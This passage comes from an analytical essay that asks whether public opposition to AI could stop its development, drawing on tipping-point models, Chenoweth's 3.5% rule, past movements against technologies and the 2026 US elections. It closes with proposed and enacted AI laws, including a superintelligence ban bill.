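Iran fits this account. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah's position to be very secure, but he was in exile 16 months later. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately expected the Shah to survive.

Opposition to AI is less likely to be hidden, at least in democracies. Americans can criticise AI without risking prison, and about two-thirds of them tell pollsters that it is developing too fast. Anonymous surveys also let people answer privately, so if a large majority privately wanted a ban, polls should already have shown it.

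People have more reason to hide their views at work. *Leaders Assume Employees Are Excited About AI. They're Wrong* (Lovich, Meier and Taylor, 2025) reports that 76% of executives believed employees were enthusiastic about AI, but only 31% of employees without management duties agreed. Some workers may be hiding their doubts, but executives may also be assuming that others share their enthusiasm.

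Hidden opposition in AI laboratories could matter more than hidden opposition elsewhere. Kuran's model gives influential people more weight, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Similarly, a few hundred leading AI researchers might count for more than a million people who have never trained a model.

### Do people misjudge what others think of AI?

A sudden revelation of public opinion would help opponents only if people now underestimate how many others oppose AI. The most direct evidence suggests the opposite. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each. Participants consistently thought others were less positive about AI than they were, and this made participants less willing to adopt it. If the same is true of the wider public, telling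 people what others think would help AI companies more than their opponents.

People seem to make a different kind of error when they estimate how much others use AI. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports on psychological research in which people expected others to use AI tools for communication more often than they would themselves. Someone can believe both that everybody else uses AI and that nobody likes it much.

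None of these studies measured people's estimates of how many others want AI development stopped. A paper on climate change did measure such estimates for policy support, and its title gives the main result: *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*. In more recent research, described in Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, people greatly underestimated how many others had common habits and greatly overestimated how many made less common choices.

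If people's guesses about public opinion on AI are also too close to 50%, they will underestimate the size of the majority who think AI is moving too fast and overestimate the size of the minority who would ban it. Publishing accurate figures might then strengthen calls for a slower pace and weaken calls for a ban.

Many people also expect opponents to lose. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, very few Americans believed that expert-level or superhuman AI would never exist, and half expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards. That expectation could discourage people from joining a campaign they might otherwise support. But it is not evidence that they misjudge public opinion, because someone can know that most of their neighbours dislike AI and still expect the companies to win.

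### What the 3.5% figure counts

Activists often cite a much smaller number, 3.5%. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that almost no government had survived a campaign in which at least that share of its population took part at the same time. The figure comes from Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006.

Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) explains that each campaign in the dataset had at least 1,000 participants and tried to overthrow a regime, not merely reform it. A campaign counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak and without material aid from abroad. Commons Library, an online archive for campaigners, adds that the dataset also included struggles for independence. These rules excluded the American civil-rights movement. They would also exclude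 a campaign to ban superintelligence, because it would seek a new law rather than the overthrow of a government.

The 3.5% is the share of the population that took part in a campaign at its peak, usually in a single mass demonstration or, for armed campaigns, as fighters. It does not include people who agreed but stayed at home. Chenoweth believes that public support is usually much broader than participation, but for most of the campaigns there are no opinion polls to measure it. A survey in which 3.5% of people want AI stopped would therefore not show that opposition was close to the rule's threshold.

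Large demonstrations may help a campaign by disrupting the economy, revealing wider sympathy for it and persuading members of the elite to change sides. Like a government, an AI company depends on people who could desert it, such as its engineers and investors. But a government can fall within days if its police refuse orders, while a company that loses some engineers can hire others, or a rival can take its place.

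The 3.5% rule has at least two exceptions, which the Center for American Progress dates to 1962 in Brunei and 2011–2014 in Bahrain. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) notes that the Bahraini movement failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Reaching that figure is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for success, and Chenoweth calls it a rule of thumb.

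The 3.5% rule may also be a worse guide now. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% since 2010, according to Harvard Magazine. One reason may be that social media makes it easy to gather a crowd, so a large protest is no longer evidence of months of organising. The campaigns in the original dataset also took place before the rule was known. A movement that gathers 3.5% of the population just to meet the rule may lack the organisation that helped earlier movements succeed.

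### Private benefits from using AI

In Centola's experiment, people earned more by doing what others did. Suppose a game pays a dollar for choosing the same name as a partner and nothing otherwise. A player who expects 60% of her partners to use the new name will switch to it, because it earns an average of 60 cents a round and the old name earns 40. But AI also rewards people who keep using it when others stop.

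If the old name pays an extra 50 cents every time, whatever the partner does, she expects to earn 90 cents by using it, so she keeps it. She will switch only when she expects more than 75% of her partners to use the new name. If the extra payment is a dollar, she gains nothing by switching even if everyone else already has.

A translator deciding whether to give up her chatbot is in a similar position, and she may even gain more by keeping it as her competitors give theirs up. An AI company may likewise gain more by continuing as its rivals pause. Tipping-point models therefore fit poorly when the behaviour that has to spread is refusing to use or build AI.

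The results from Centola and colleagues fit better where a group rewards its members for refusing AI. If the other illustrators in Daniel's professional association shun anyone who uses image generators, a member who gives them up gains friends and perhaps commissions. Centola and colleagues thought their results might apply best to organisations with clear boundaries and rewards for going along with peers.

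Support for a law is different again, because Marta can favour a ban on superintelligence and still keep her chatbot. Support for the ban could spread among her friends much as opinions do in the conversation model. But if the law would also take away her chatbot, she would have a personal reason to resist their arguments.

Opinion about AI also has more than two sides, whereas in the models a person who leaves one camp ends up in the other. Most American voters prefer safety standards to a ban when pollsters offer both. Determined opponents could therefore persuade many people that AI is dangerous but create a majority for standards instead of a ban.

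### Conversation takes time

Even a minority above the tipping point needs time to win. In the first conversation model, each person speaks once per unit of time on average. If the 250 steps in the simulation with two committed groups are these units, and people discuss AI policy once a week, winning could take almost five years, which is longer than ChatGPT had existed by December 2026.

A committed minority would become a majority faster if it were well above the tipping point, and more slowly if people seldom talked about the subject. Many Americans seldom think about AI's long-term effects, so they probably discuss them less often than the assumed once a week. AI would also keep changing in the meantime, so by the time someone accepts the case for halting one generation of it, the next may already be in use.

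News can change opinion faster than conversation because it reaches millions of people at once. An AI accident could turn people against the technology directly or, as in Kuran's model, show those who already object that others do too. The conversation models leave out such shocks, so they may overestimate how long a change would take.

### Opponents at 20% to 30%

When surveys offered an alternative to a ban, roughly 20% to 30% of Americans still wanted a ban, depending on the question and the kind of AI. If all these people are treated as a committed minority, different models give very different predictions.

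In Granovetter's model, a movement that has reached 25% will grow if more than 25% of people have thresholds of 25% or lower, and stop otherwise. Nobody has measured these thresholds, so the model gives no prediction. The conversation model with a single committed group predicts that opponents would almost certainly win, since even 20% is twice the tipping point. Centola's results suggest that opponents would fail at 20% and succeed at 25% or 30%. In Kuran's model, the result depends on how many opponents people expect. If they expect 25%, opposition would become unanimous in his first example but disappear in his second.

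When both sides have committed groups, the result depends heavily on the size of the other one. The equations in the second paper by Xie and colleagues give these final shares if 25% of the population is committed to opposing AI:

| Committed supporters of AI | Opposed in the end | In favour in the end | Holding both opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| 20% | 56% | 32% | 12% |
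| 30% | 37% | 52% | 11% |

If AI's only committed supporters were the 5% to 8% of American voters who are strongly enthusiastic about it, the equations predict that opponents would become an overwhelming majority.

Chenoweth's figure measures turnout rather than opinion, and it shows how much harder it is to assemble a crowd than to win support in a poll. In the United States, 3.5% of the population is nearly 12 million people. If 20% to 30% of the population wanted AI stopped, between one in nine and one in six of those supporters would have to turn out for the same event.

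These numbers are not forecasts, mainly because people who choose a ban in a survey are not necessarily committed to it. In the conversation model, a committed person keeps raising the subject and never changes their mind. AI ranked last among 13 issues in the September 2026 poll of registered voters, which suggests that few of them are that committed. The model also implies that if a quarter of Americans had been that committed since 2023, concern about AI would have risen steeply, but in Pew's surveys it has barely changed.

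There may be very few committed opponents. Even if everyone who has signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* were American, they would be only about one in 2,000 US adults. The signatures are a rough guide, because some committed opponents have surely never heard of the statement and many who signed it have probably done nothing since. But there would have to be about 200 times as many committed opponents as signatories to reach even the 10% tipping point.

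## What became of earlier movements against a technology?

Movements against a technology have ended in different ways. The British state crushed the Luddites. Opponents of nuclear power became a majority in several countries, some of which are now moving back toward it. Farmers grow genetically modified crops widely in the Americas but hardly at all in Europe. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning with little resistance. The United States banned alcohol but repealed the ban within 14 years.

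The outcomes of these movements seem to depend partly on who would lose from a ban, whether a visible disaster changes public opinion, whether a substitute exists, and whether one country can act alone.

### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers raided workshops and smashed machines they blamed for low pay and shoddy goods. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, a legendary weaver, and signed his name to threatening letters. The movement began in Nottingham and spread to Yorkshire and the North West. Luddites objected to particular uses of machinery, and many worked with machines themselves.

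Mill owners shot at Luddite attackers, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and courts hanged some Luddites and transported others to penal colonies. Nobody knows how many people agreed with the movement, because there were no opinion polls and few workers could vote. But sympathy could be wide where machines had destroyed livelihoods. When rioters attacked power looms in Lancashire in 1826, much of the local population supported them. In Bolton, 1,500 of the 6,000 handloom weavers had no work that year, and another 1,500 had only half their usual work.

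A ban on textile machines would have cost mill owners their profits. Customers could still have bought handmade cloth, but at a higher price. The weavers lost their incomes gradually, so there was no single disaster to alarm people outside the trade.

Britain also had foreign competitors, and for decades it tried to keep its textile machinery from them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes how smugglers took machines, blueprints and skilled workers out of England from the 1780s until the 1840s, when the government repealed its export bans as futile. If Britain had stopped using the machines, it would probably have lost much of its textile trade to countries that used them.

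### Nuclear power before the accidents

Austria's parliament voted unanimously to build a nuclear power plant, and work began at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, in 1972. In 1976 the government started a campaign to teach the public about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. The campaign led to a public debate, and large demonstrations followed in 1977.

On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected a law that would have let a finished nuclear plant start up, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The plant, which had cost about €1.4 billion in today's money, never opened, and parliament banned nuclear power the following month. The vote and the ban both came before the first famous reactor accident, so a movement can win a majority without a disaster.

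### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent damage to anyone's health. Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the months that followed. In the Harris poll, Americans' support for building more plants exceeded opposition by 26 percentage points before the accident. The lead fell to 1 point shortly afterwards, recovered to 19 by August, briefly turned negative in the autumn and stood at 12 in January 1980.

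Opinion on nuclear power then looked much like opinion on AI now. Only 15% to 20% of Americans wanted to shut all nuclear plants permanently, close to the 21% of voters who in 2026 preferred a ban on more powerful AI to safety standards. But 67% to 75% approved of a conditional prohibition, a halt to new plants until safety questions were answered. Resources also found that pollsters could shift opposition by 40 points by changing how strongly the question assured people of safety.

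According to Resources' *The accident heard around the world*, opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden after the accident, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. Yet 76% of French people thought the accident was serious or catastrophic, so people can take an accident seriously without becoming more opposed to the technology in their own country.

The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 was far worse than the accident at Three Mile Island, but its effect on American opinion is disputed. Gallup asked Americans whether nuclear operations should be cut back until stricter rules were in place. In 1976, 40% said yes, compared with 66% just after Three Mile Island, 55% in 1980 and 66% again just after Chernobyl. The sociologist Eugene Rosa analysed 26 years of polls and concluded that Chernobyl had little effect, as IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel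 Nuclear Support* reports. In his data, opposition to new plants grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. Both findings could be right, because most of the rise from 55% to 66% may have come before Chernobyl.

In Italy, Chernobyl led to a referendum in 1987 that effectively ended the country's nuclear programme. Italians voted on who could choose the sites of plants, payments to the towns that hosted them, and the state electricity company's projects abroad, but not on a ban. They rejected nuclear power again in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

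American opponents of nuclear power never won a national ban, but they got much of what they wanted. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that no US reactor begun after 1978 was completed until Vogtle Unit 3 in 2023. It attributes the gap to steadily stricter regulation that made new plants unprofitable. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that safety oversight raised construction costs tenfold. Regulation probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged companies from building.

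Regulators had reason to be strict, because people blame them for approving a plant that has an accident but seldom for the benefits lost when a plant is never built. The slowdown also reinforced itself, since companies that built fewer plants had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

### The return of nuclear power

Support for nuclear energy has since recovered. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that 61% of Americans favoured it in 2025, whereas a majority had opposed it in 2016. But fewer support having a plant nearby. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 53% opposed having a nuclear plant in their area and 45% favoured it.

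Several governments are also lifting their restrictions on nuclear power. In June 2026, the Swiss parliament voted to allow new nuclear plants again, although APA's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026) notes that voters will make the final decision. Italy's Senate approved a legal framework for nuclear power in September by 81 votes to 51. Associated Press' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) cites a poll in which about 55% of Italians supported next-generation plants. Support was strongest among younger people, who have no memory of Chernobyl.

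In November, about 62% of voters in Taiwan chose to abandon the nuclear phase-out policy, according to preliminary results in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The opposition party behind the referendum argued that AI and semiconductor companies needed a stable electricity supply, Wu reported in *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026). The vote does not oblige the government to build or restart any plant, and one political scientist told Wu that the issue had hardly come up during the campaign.

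Countries could give up nuclear power because they had substitutes, but a ban on a technology is harder to keep once its substitutes become scarce. Austria built a coal-fired power station near Zwentendorf, and Italy imported electricity, much of it from its neighbours' nuclear plants. Germany relied on Russian gas to back up its wind and solar power. When Russia invaded Ukraine and the gas stopped, energy prices surged and factories closed, according to Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026).

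Each country could also give up nuclear power on its own. France's reactors, for example, did Austria no great commercial or military harm. The losses were large in total, but people experienced them as slightly higher bills and dirtier air, so few voters noticed them until prices rose.

### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996. These varieties now cover more than 90% of the US area planted with each crop, and farmers in Brazil and Argentina also grow them widely. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2015 it let member states ban the cultivation of approved crops, and 17 of the 28 did so throughout their territory. In a 2010 EU-wide survey, 61% of people disagreed that genetically modified food should be encouraged, while 23% agreed.

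An unrelated disaster may have strengthened resistance to these crops, though no disaster involving the crops themselves explains it. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". The first shipments of modified soybeans reached Europe later that year, when people had little trust in official promises about food.

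European shoppers gave up almost nothing they could notice when Europe resisted genetically modified crops. The early crops made it easier for farmers to control weeds and insects, but the food was no tastier and not noticeably cheaper, and farmers could readily use conventional seed instead. In 2006 the United States, Canada and Argentina won a World Trade Organization case over the EU's delays in approving the crops, but most European countries still did not plant them.

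Europe kept using genetically modified crops. Its farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it genetically modified. A country could likewise forbid companies to train AI within its borders while its citizens kept using foreign systems. Such a ban would satisfy people who object to a local data centre, but not those who fear superintelligence.

### Human cloning

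In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Later that year UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, unanimously adopted a declaration against the reproductive cloning of humans, and dozens of countries later banned it. In American polls around 2001, about nine in ten people said cloning humans was morally wrong.

Nobody had cloned a person, so the ban on human cloning did not follow a disaster. (A company with ties to a UFO religion announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never proved it.) Few people lost by the ban, because infertile couples could try in vitro fertilisation or a donor, no company had a product to sell, and no government worried about falling behind a rival that cloned people.

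Cloning bans met more resistance when they covered embryo research as well as cloned babies. Some scientists wanted to clone embryos as a source of stem cells for treating disease, and governments that supported this research opposed a treaty against all human cloning. After four years of debate, the UN General Assembly settled in 2005 for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The US government had long pushed for a complete ban, but Congress never passed a federal law even against reproductive cloning, partly because its members disagreed about embryo research.

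### Alcohol prohibition

The Anti-Saloon League, founded in Ohio in 1893, campaigned solely against alcohol. It supported candidates of either party who would vote against alcohol, even if they drank themselves, and worked to defeat those who would not. Its supporters would switch parties over the issue, so they could decide close elections without being a majority. Unlike committed minorities in tipping-point models, which have to convert most of the population, the League needed only enough legislators to pass its laws.

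Two events also helped it. The federal income tax, introduced in 1913, made the government less dependent on taxing alcohol, and the First World War turned many people against brewers of German descent. The states ratified a constitutional amendment in January 1919, and Prohibition began a year later. There were no reliable polls, so nobody knows whether most Americans wanted it.

Under Prohibition, millions of drinkers lost something they enjoyed, and brewers, distillers and saloon keepers lost their livelihoods. People replaced legal alcohol mainly with illegal alcohol, which they made at home or smuggled from Canada and the Caribbean. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking at first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to between 60% and 70% of that level within several years. The ban's effect shrank as suppliers and customers adapted.

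The Depression made the jobs and tax revenue lost to Prohibition harder to accept. In 1933, about 73% of voters chose delegates who favoured repeal, and Prohibition ended that December. The League had shown that an organised minority can win a ban, but it could not get everyone who wanted to drink to accept it.

### Which conditions does AI share?

The comparison depends on whether a ban would cover the AI that people use now or only superintelligence.

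| Technology | Who would lose, or did lose, by a ban | Visible disaster | Substitute | Could one country act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines | Mill owners and buyers of cloth | No | Handmade cloth, at a higher price | Only by losing trade |
| Nuclear power | Electricity customers | In some countries, but not before Austria's vote | Coal, gas and imports | Yes |
| Genetically modified crops | Farmers and seed companies | Only an unrelated one | Conventional crops | Yes |
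| Human reproductive cloning | Very few people | No | Fertility treatment | Yes |
| Alcohol | Drinkers and the drinks trade | No | Mostly illegal alcohol | Yes, but smugglers weakened the ban |
| Current AI | Over a billion users, and investors | None like Chernobyl | Human work and older software | Only by falling behind rivals |
| Superintelligence | Investors and future beneficiaries | None like Chernobyl | Current AI, for many purposes | Not if the aim is to protect everyone |

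A ban on current AI would run into the same difficulties as Prohibition and the Luddites. Many users would resent losing their chatbots, and AI models that are already public would be easier to copy than alcohol was to smuggle. Companies have invested heavily in AI, and governments fear giving rival states an advantage.

A ban aimed only at superintelligence looks more like the ban on cloning, because nobody uses superintelligence yet. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for a ban that would let people keep today's chatbots and make exceptions for medical AI under adequate oversight. *The Closing Window* proposes a similar plan, which would limit the computing power developers may use to train new systems.

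A ban on superintelligence could also meet the resistance that broader bans on cloning met. The same research may lead to both superintelligence and better medicine, just as cloning embryos promised both babies and stem cells, so supporters and opponents could argue for years over where the ban should begin.

Superintelligence differs from cloning in other respects. Companies are spending enormous sums to build it, while nobody had much money at stake in cloned babies. Enforcement would also have to go much further. *The Closing Window* proposes to move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chip production and restrict some research.

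Rivalry between states also makes a prohibition harder, although some opponents think a shared danger removes this difficulty. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that every government should in principle be able to agree to a prohibition, because no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. This argument works only if governments believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that trusted its own engineers to control it might still see an advantage in building it first.

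National bans would also achieve less against superintelligence than they did against nuclear power. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one. A single superintelligent system might endanger everyone. Austria could reduce its own risk by never starting up its one nuclear plant, but refusing to build superintelligence would not protect it from a system built in another country.

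If AI follows the American experience with nuclear power, an accident could quickly turn opinion against it, but some of the effect would fade within months. Opponents who rely on accidents would have to get laws passed before the alarm faded. Opponents of nuclear power in Austria won without an accident, but they needed to stop only one plant, which had not yet supplied any electricity.

### Wider evidence on restraint

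The five cases chosen here prove little because they are unusually famous and differ in many ways besides the four compared. Even with only yes-or-no answers, four questions allow 16 combinations, so five cases cannot show which condition mattered most. Someone who chose leaded petrol, handguns and supersonic airliners instead might reach a different conclusion.

Wider surveys suggest that restraint is more common than it seems. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists technologies that governments or companies delayed, abandoned or never built, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet internet. Some were held back for reasons unrelated to danger. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint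 because they forget the weapons that states considered but never built.

His list may also include unbuilt technologies that would have been useless, and giving those up took little restraint. Nor can the list show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out most failed attempts.

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, and AI Impacts estimates that about ten countries have such weapons. If each programme belonged to a different country, roughly seven in ten ended without a bomb. But the countries that did build bombs still have enough of them to cause a catastrophe, so a similar success rate with superintelligence would not satisfy people who want nobody to build it.

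AI Impacts has also studied cases in which people held back from a technology despite strong incentives to use it, and investigated three in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. In these cases the potential benefits were worth up to trillions of dollars, but social norms, often backed by regulation, kept people from pursuing them. AI Impacts' main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to those who paid for the work. AI companies expect to keep far more of the value they create. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists genetically modified crops only as a plausible case, which the organization has not investigated.

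Norms may also be weaker in AI because the field is already large. Geoengineering was long taboo among climate scientists, but after the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Many thousands of people have already built careers on AI, so a taboo among researchers would be hard to establish.

*Muddling Along* gives more reason to think a ban could work. It argues that innovation usually happens in a few places and doesn't simply move abroad when regulation suppresses it, and that only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. Most of its evidence for worldwide pauses covers about 50 years, so it is weak evidence about a permanent ban. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives less reason for optimism, because hardly any past technology could have multiplied economic output tenfold, as AI might.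 The closest parallels it finds are early farming and the machines of the industrial revolution, and England failed to keep those machines to itself.

Maas also thought AI lacked several features that had helped people abandon other technologies, such as a long and uncertain path to any profitable use, control by a single institution and strong public aversion. He wrote in August 2022, before ChatGPT. Since then AI has become far more profitable to sell, but public aversion has also grown, so that condition may now be partly met. A stronger test would list technologies that organised movements had tried to stop, chosen without regard to whether the movements succeeded, and compare the outcomes.

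## Could a majority against AI stop its development?

A majority could stop AI development only if enough people voted on the issue, politicians passed a law in response, officials enforced it, and other countries that build advanced AI did the same. In the United States in 2026, opposition got furthest locally, with dozens of towns voting to restrict data centres. Three large states have passed safety laws, but Congress has not passed a law to halt or slow the development of more powerful AI.

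### How much AI mattered to voters

**Salience** is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or act. Politicians can safely ignore a majority whose members all choose candidates based on other issues. Marta would back a law against superintelligence in a referendum, but in a general election she might choose the candidate who promises cheaper groceries.

EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October 2026 AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, who could name several issues as among the most important to their vote. In that survey, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports a poll of voters who could choose only one issue. About four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, leaving roughly 30% for all other issues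 combined.

The 35% includes both supporters and opponents of AI, since an investor who fears regulation may also consider AI important. Gallup asked a narrower question in October, and 30% of registered voters called data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

An issue can decide an election without being voters' top concern. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and the winner leads by 6,000 votes. If 3,001 of the winner's supporters, about 1% of all voters, had switched sides over AI, the other candidate would have won. The Anti-Saloon League used this arithmetic in its campaign against alcohol. This strategy works only if the voters who would switch are organised and can tell which candidate is on their side.

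### The November 2026 elections

Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Those concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports. The money came from two networks:

- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors.
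- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

Neither network wants AI stopped, so their contest was about how to regulate it.

Their biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters rejected regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, $21.3 million of it on this race. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

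The AI industry's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was the $4.8 million that groups linked to Leading the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) concludes that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won the races they would have won anyway, but that most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

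These losses are weak evidence of a revolt against AI. Most Republicans in close races lost whether the industry's network or the safety network had supported them, and President Trump's approval rating was only 32% to 36% in the polls EconoTimes cites. A bad year for Republicans would explain that pattern even if AI had no effect on the vote. In Ohio, an exit poll by CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. It found the same of people who thought the economy was bad, and many voters probably belonged to both groups.

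The elections do show that money has limited influence. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in 10 states could decide directly on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Only one town voted in favour of data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The measures included bans, limits on electrical power, zoning decisions and advisory questions (Redbud Consulting, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026).

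The 40 victories overstate how united the country is, because towns are more likely to hold a vote when a developer has proposed something unpopular and opponents have already organised. But data centres are unpopular nationally too. In *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters, 52% thought new data centres were bad for the country and 26% thought they were good.

Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, cites electricity costs, land use and local control as the voters' reasons. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also cites pollution. These reasons had little to do with superintelligence. A company that loses one site can look for another in a town with cheaper power or fewer objections, so local bans slow AI development mainly by making it more expensive.

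Opposition succeeded here because it could skip most of the usual steps. Voters answered a single question, so it did not matter that they cared more about grocery prices. They didn't need a party to adopt their view, and a town can enforce its own zoning rules without China's cooperation. Opponents of superintelligence cannot do this at the federal level because the United States has no national referendums. About half of the states, including California, let citizens put proposals on the ballot. Several leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, though they could move.

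### Parties and the president

Voters can choose between policies in an ordinary election only if the candidates differ on them. In the AP-NORC poll that Fortune reported, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it. In a May survey by CBS News (2026), two-thirds of adults doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately.

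Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a more detailed survey from February and March, which asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

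The political scientist Matt Levendusky, who helps run the centre's surveys of democratic institutions, thinks either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach. But if one did, some of the other party's supporters might turn against that approach. Supporters of the two parties may agree now partly because their leaders have not yet told them what to think.

Trump opposes slowing AI development, and his term runs until January 2029. Until then, a ban would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. If everyone votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators. A majority of voters, or even of Congress, would therefore not be enough unless Trump changed his mind.

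### The Sanders and Casar bill

The most far-reaching federal proposal is the bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. People who violated either measure would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also commit the United States to seek agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level agency had set its safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

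The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A broad range of tasks is much less than nearly all tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that some AI systems of 2026 already qualify. Common Dreams described the banned systems as also able to resist being shut down, but the sponsors' summary contains no such requirement.

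The definition also affects how to interpret the bill's popularity. Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters supported the proposal, but many of them may have pictured a machine from science fiction. Support would probably fall if opponents convinced people that the bill would outlaw the chatbots they use at work.

Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill had not become law by early December. According to the magazine *Reason*, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

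Even if Congress passed the full bill, the new agency would have to enforce it by monitoring advanced systems throughout their development and supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. It would need to know who was training large models, employ people who could recognise dangerous abilities, and win lawsuits over what counts as superintelligence. The president would nominate its head, so an administration that disliked the law could enforce it half-heartedly.

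### What the states passed instead

California, New York and Illinois chose to regulate developers instead of stopping them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

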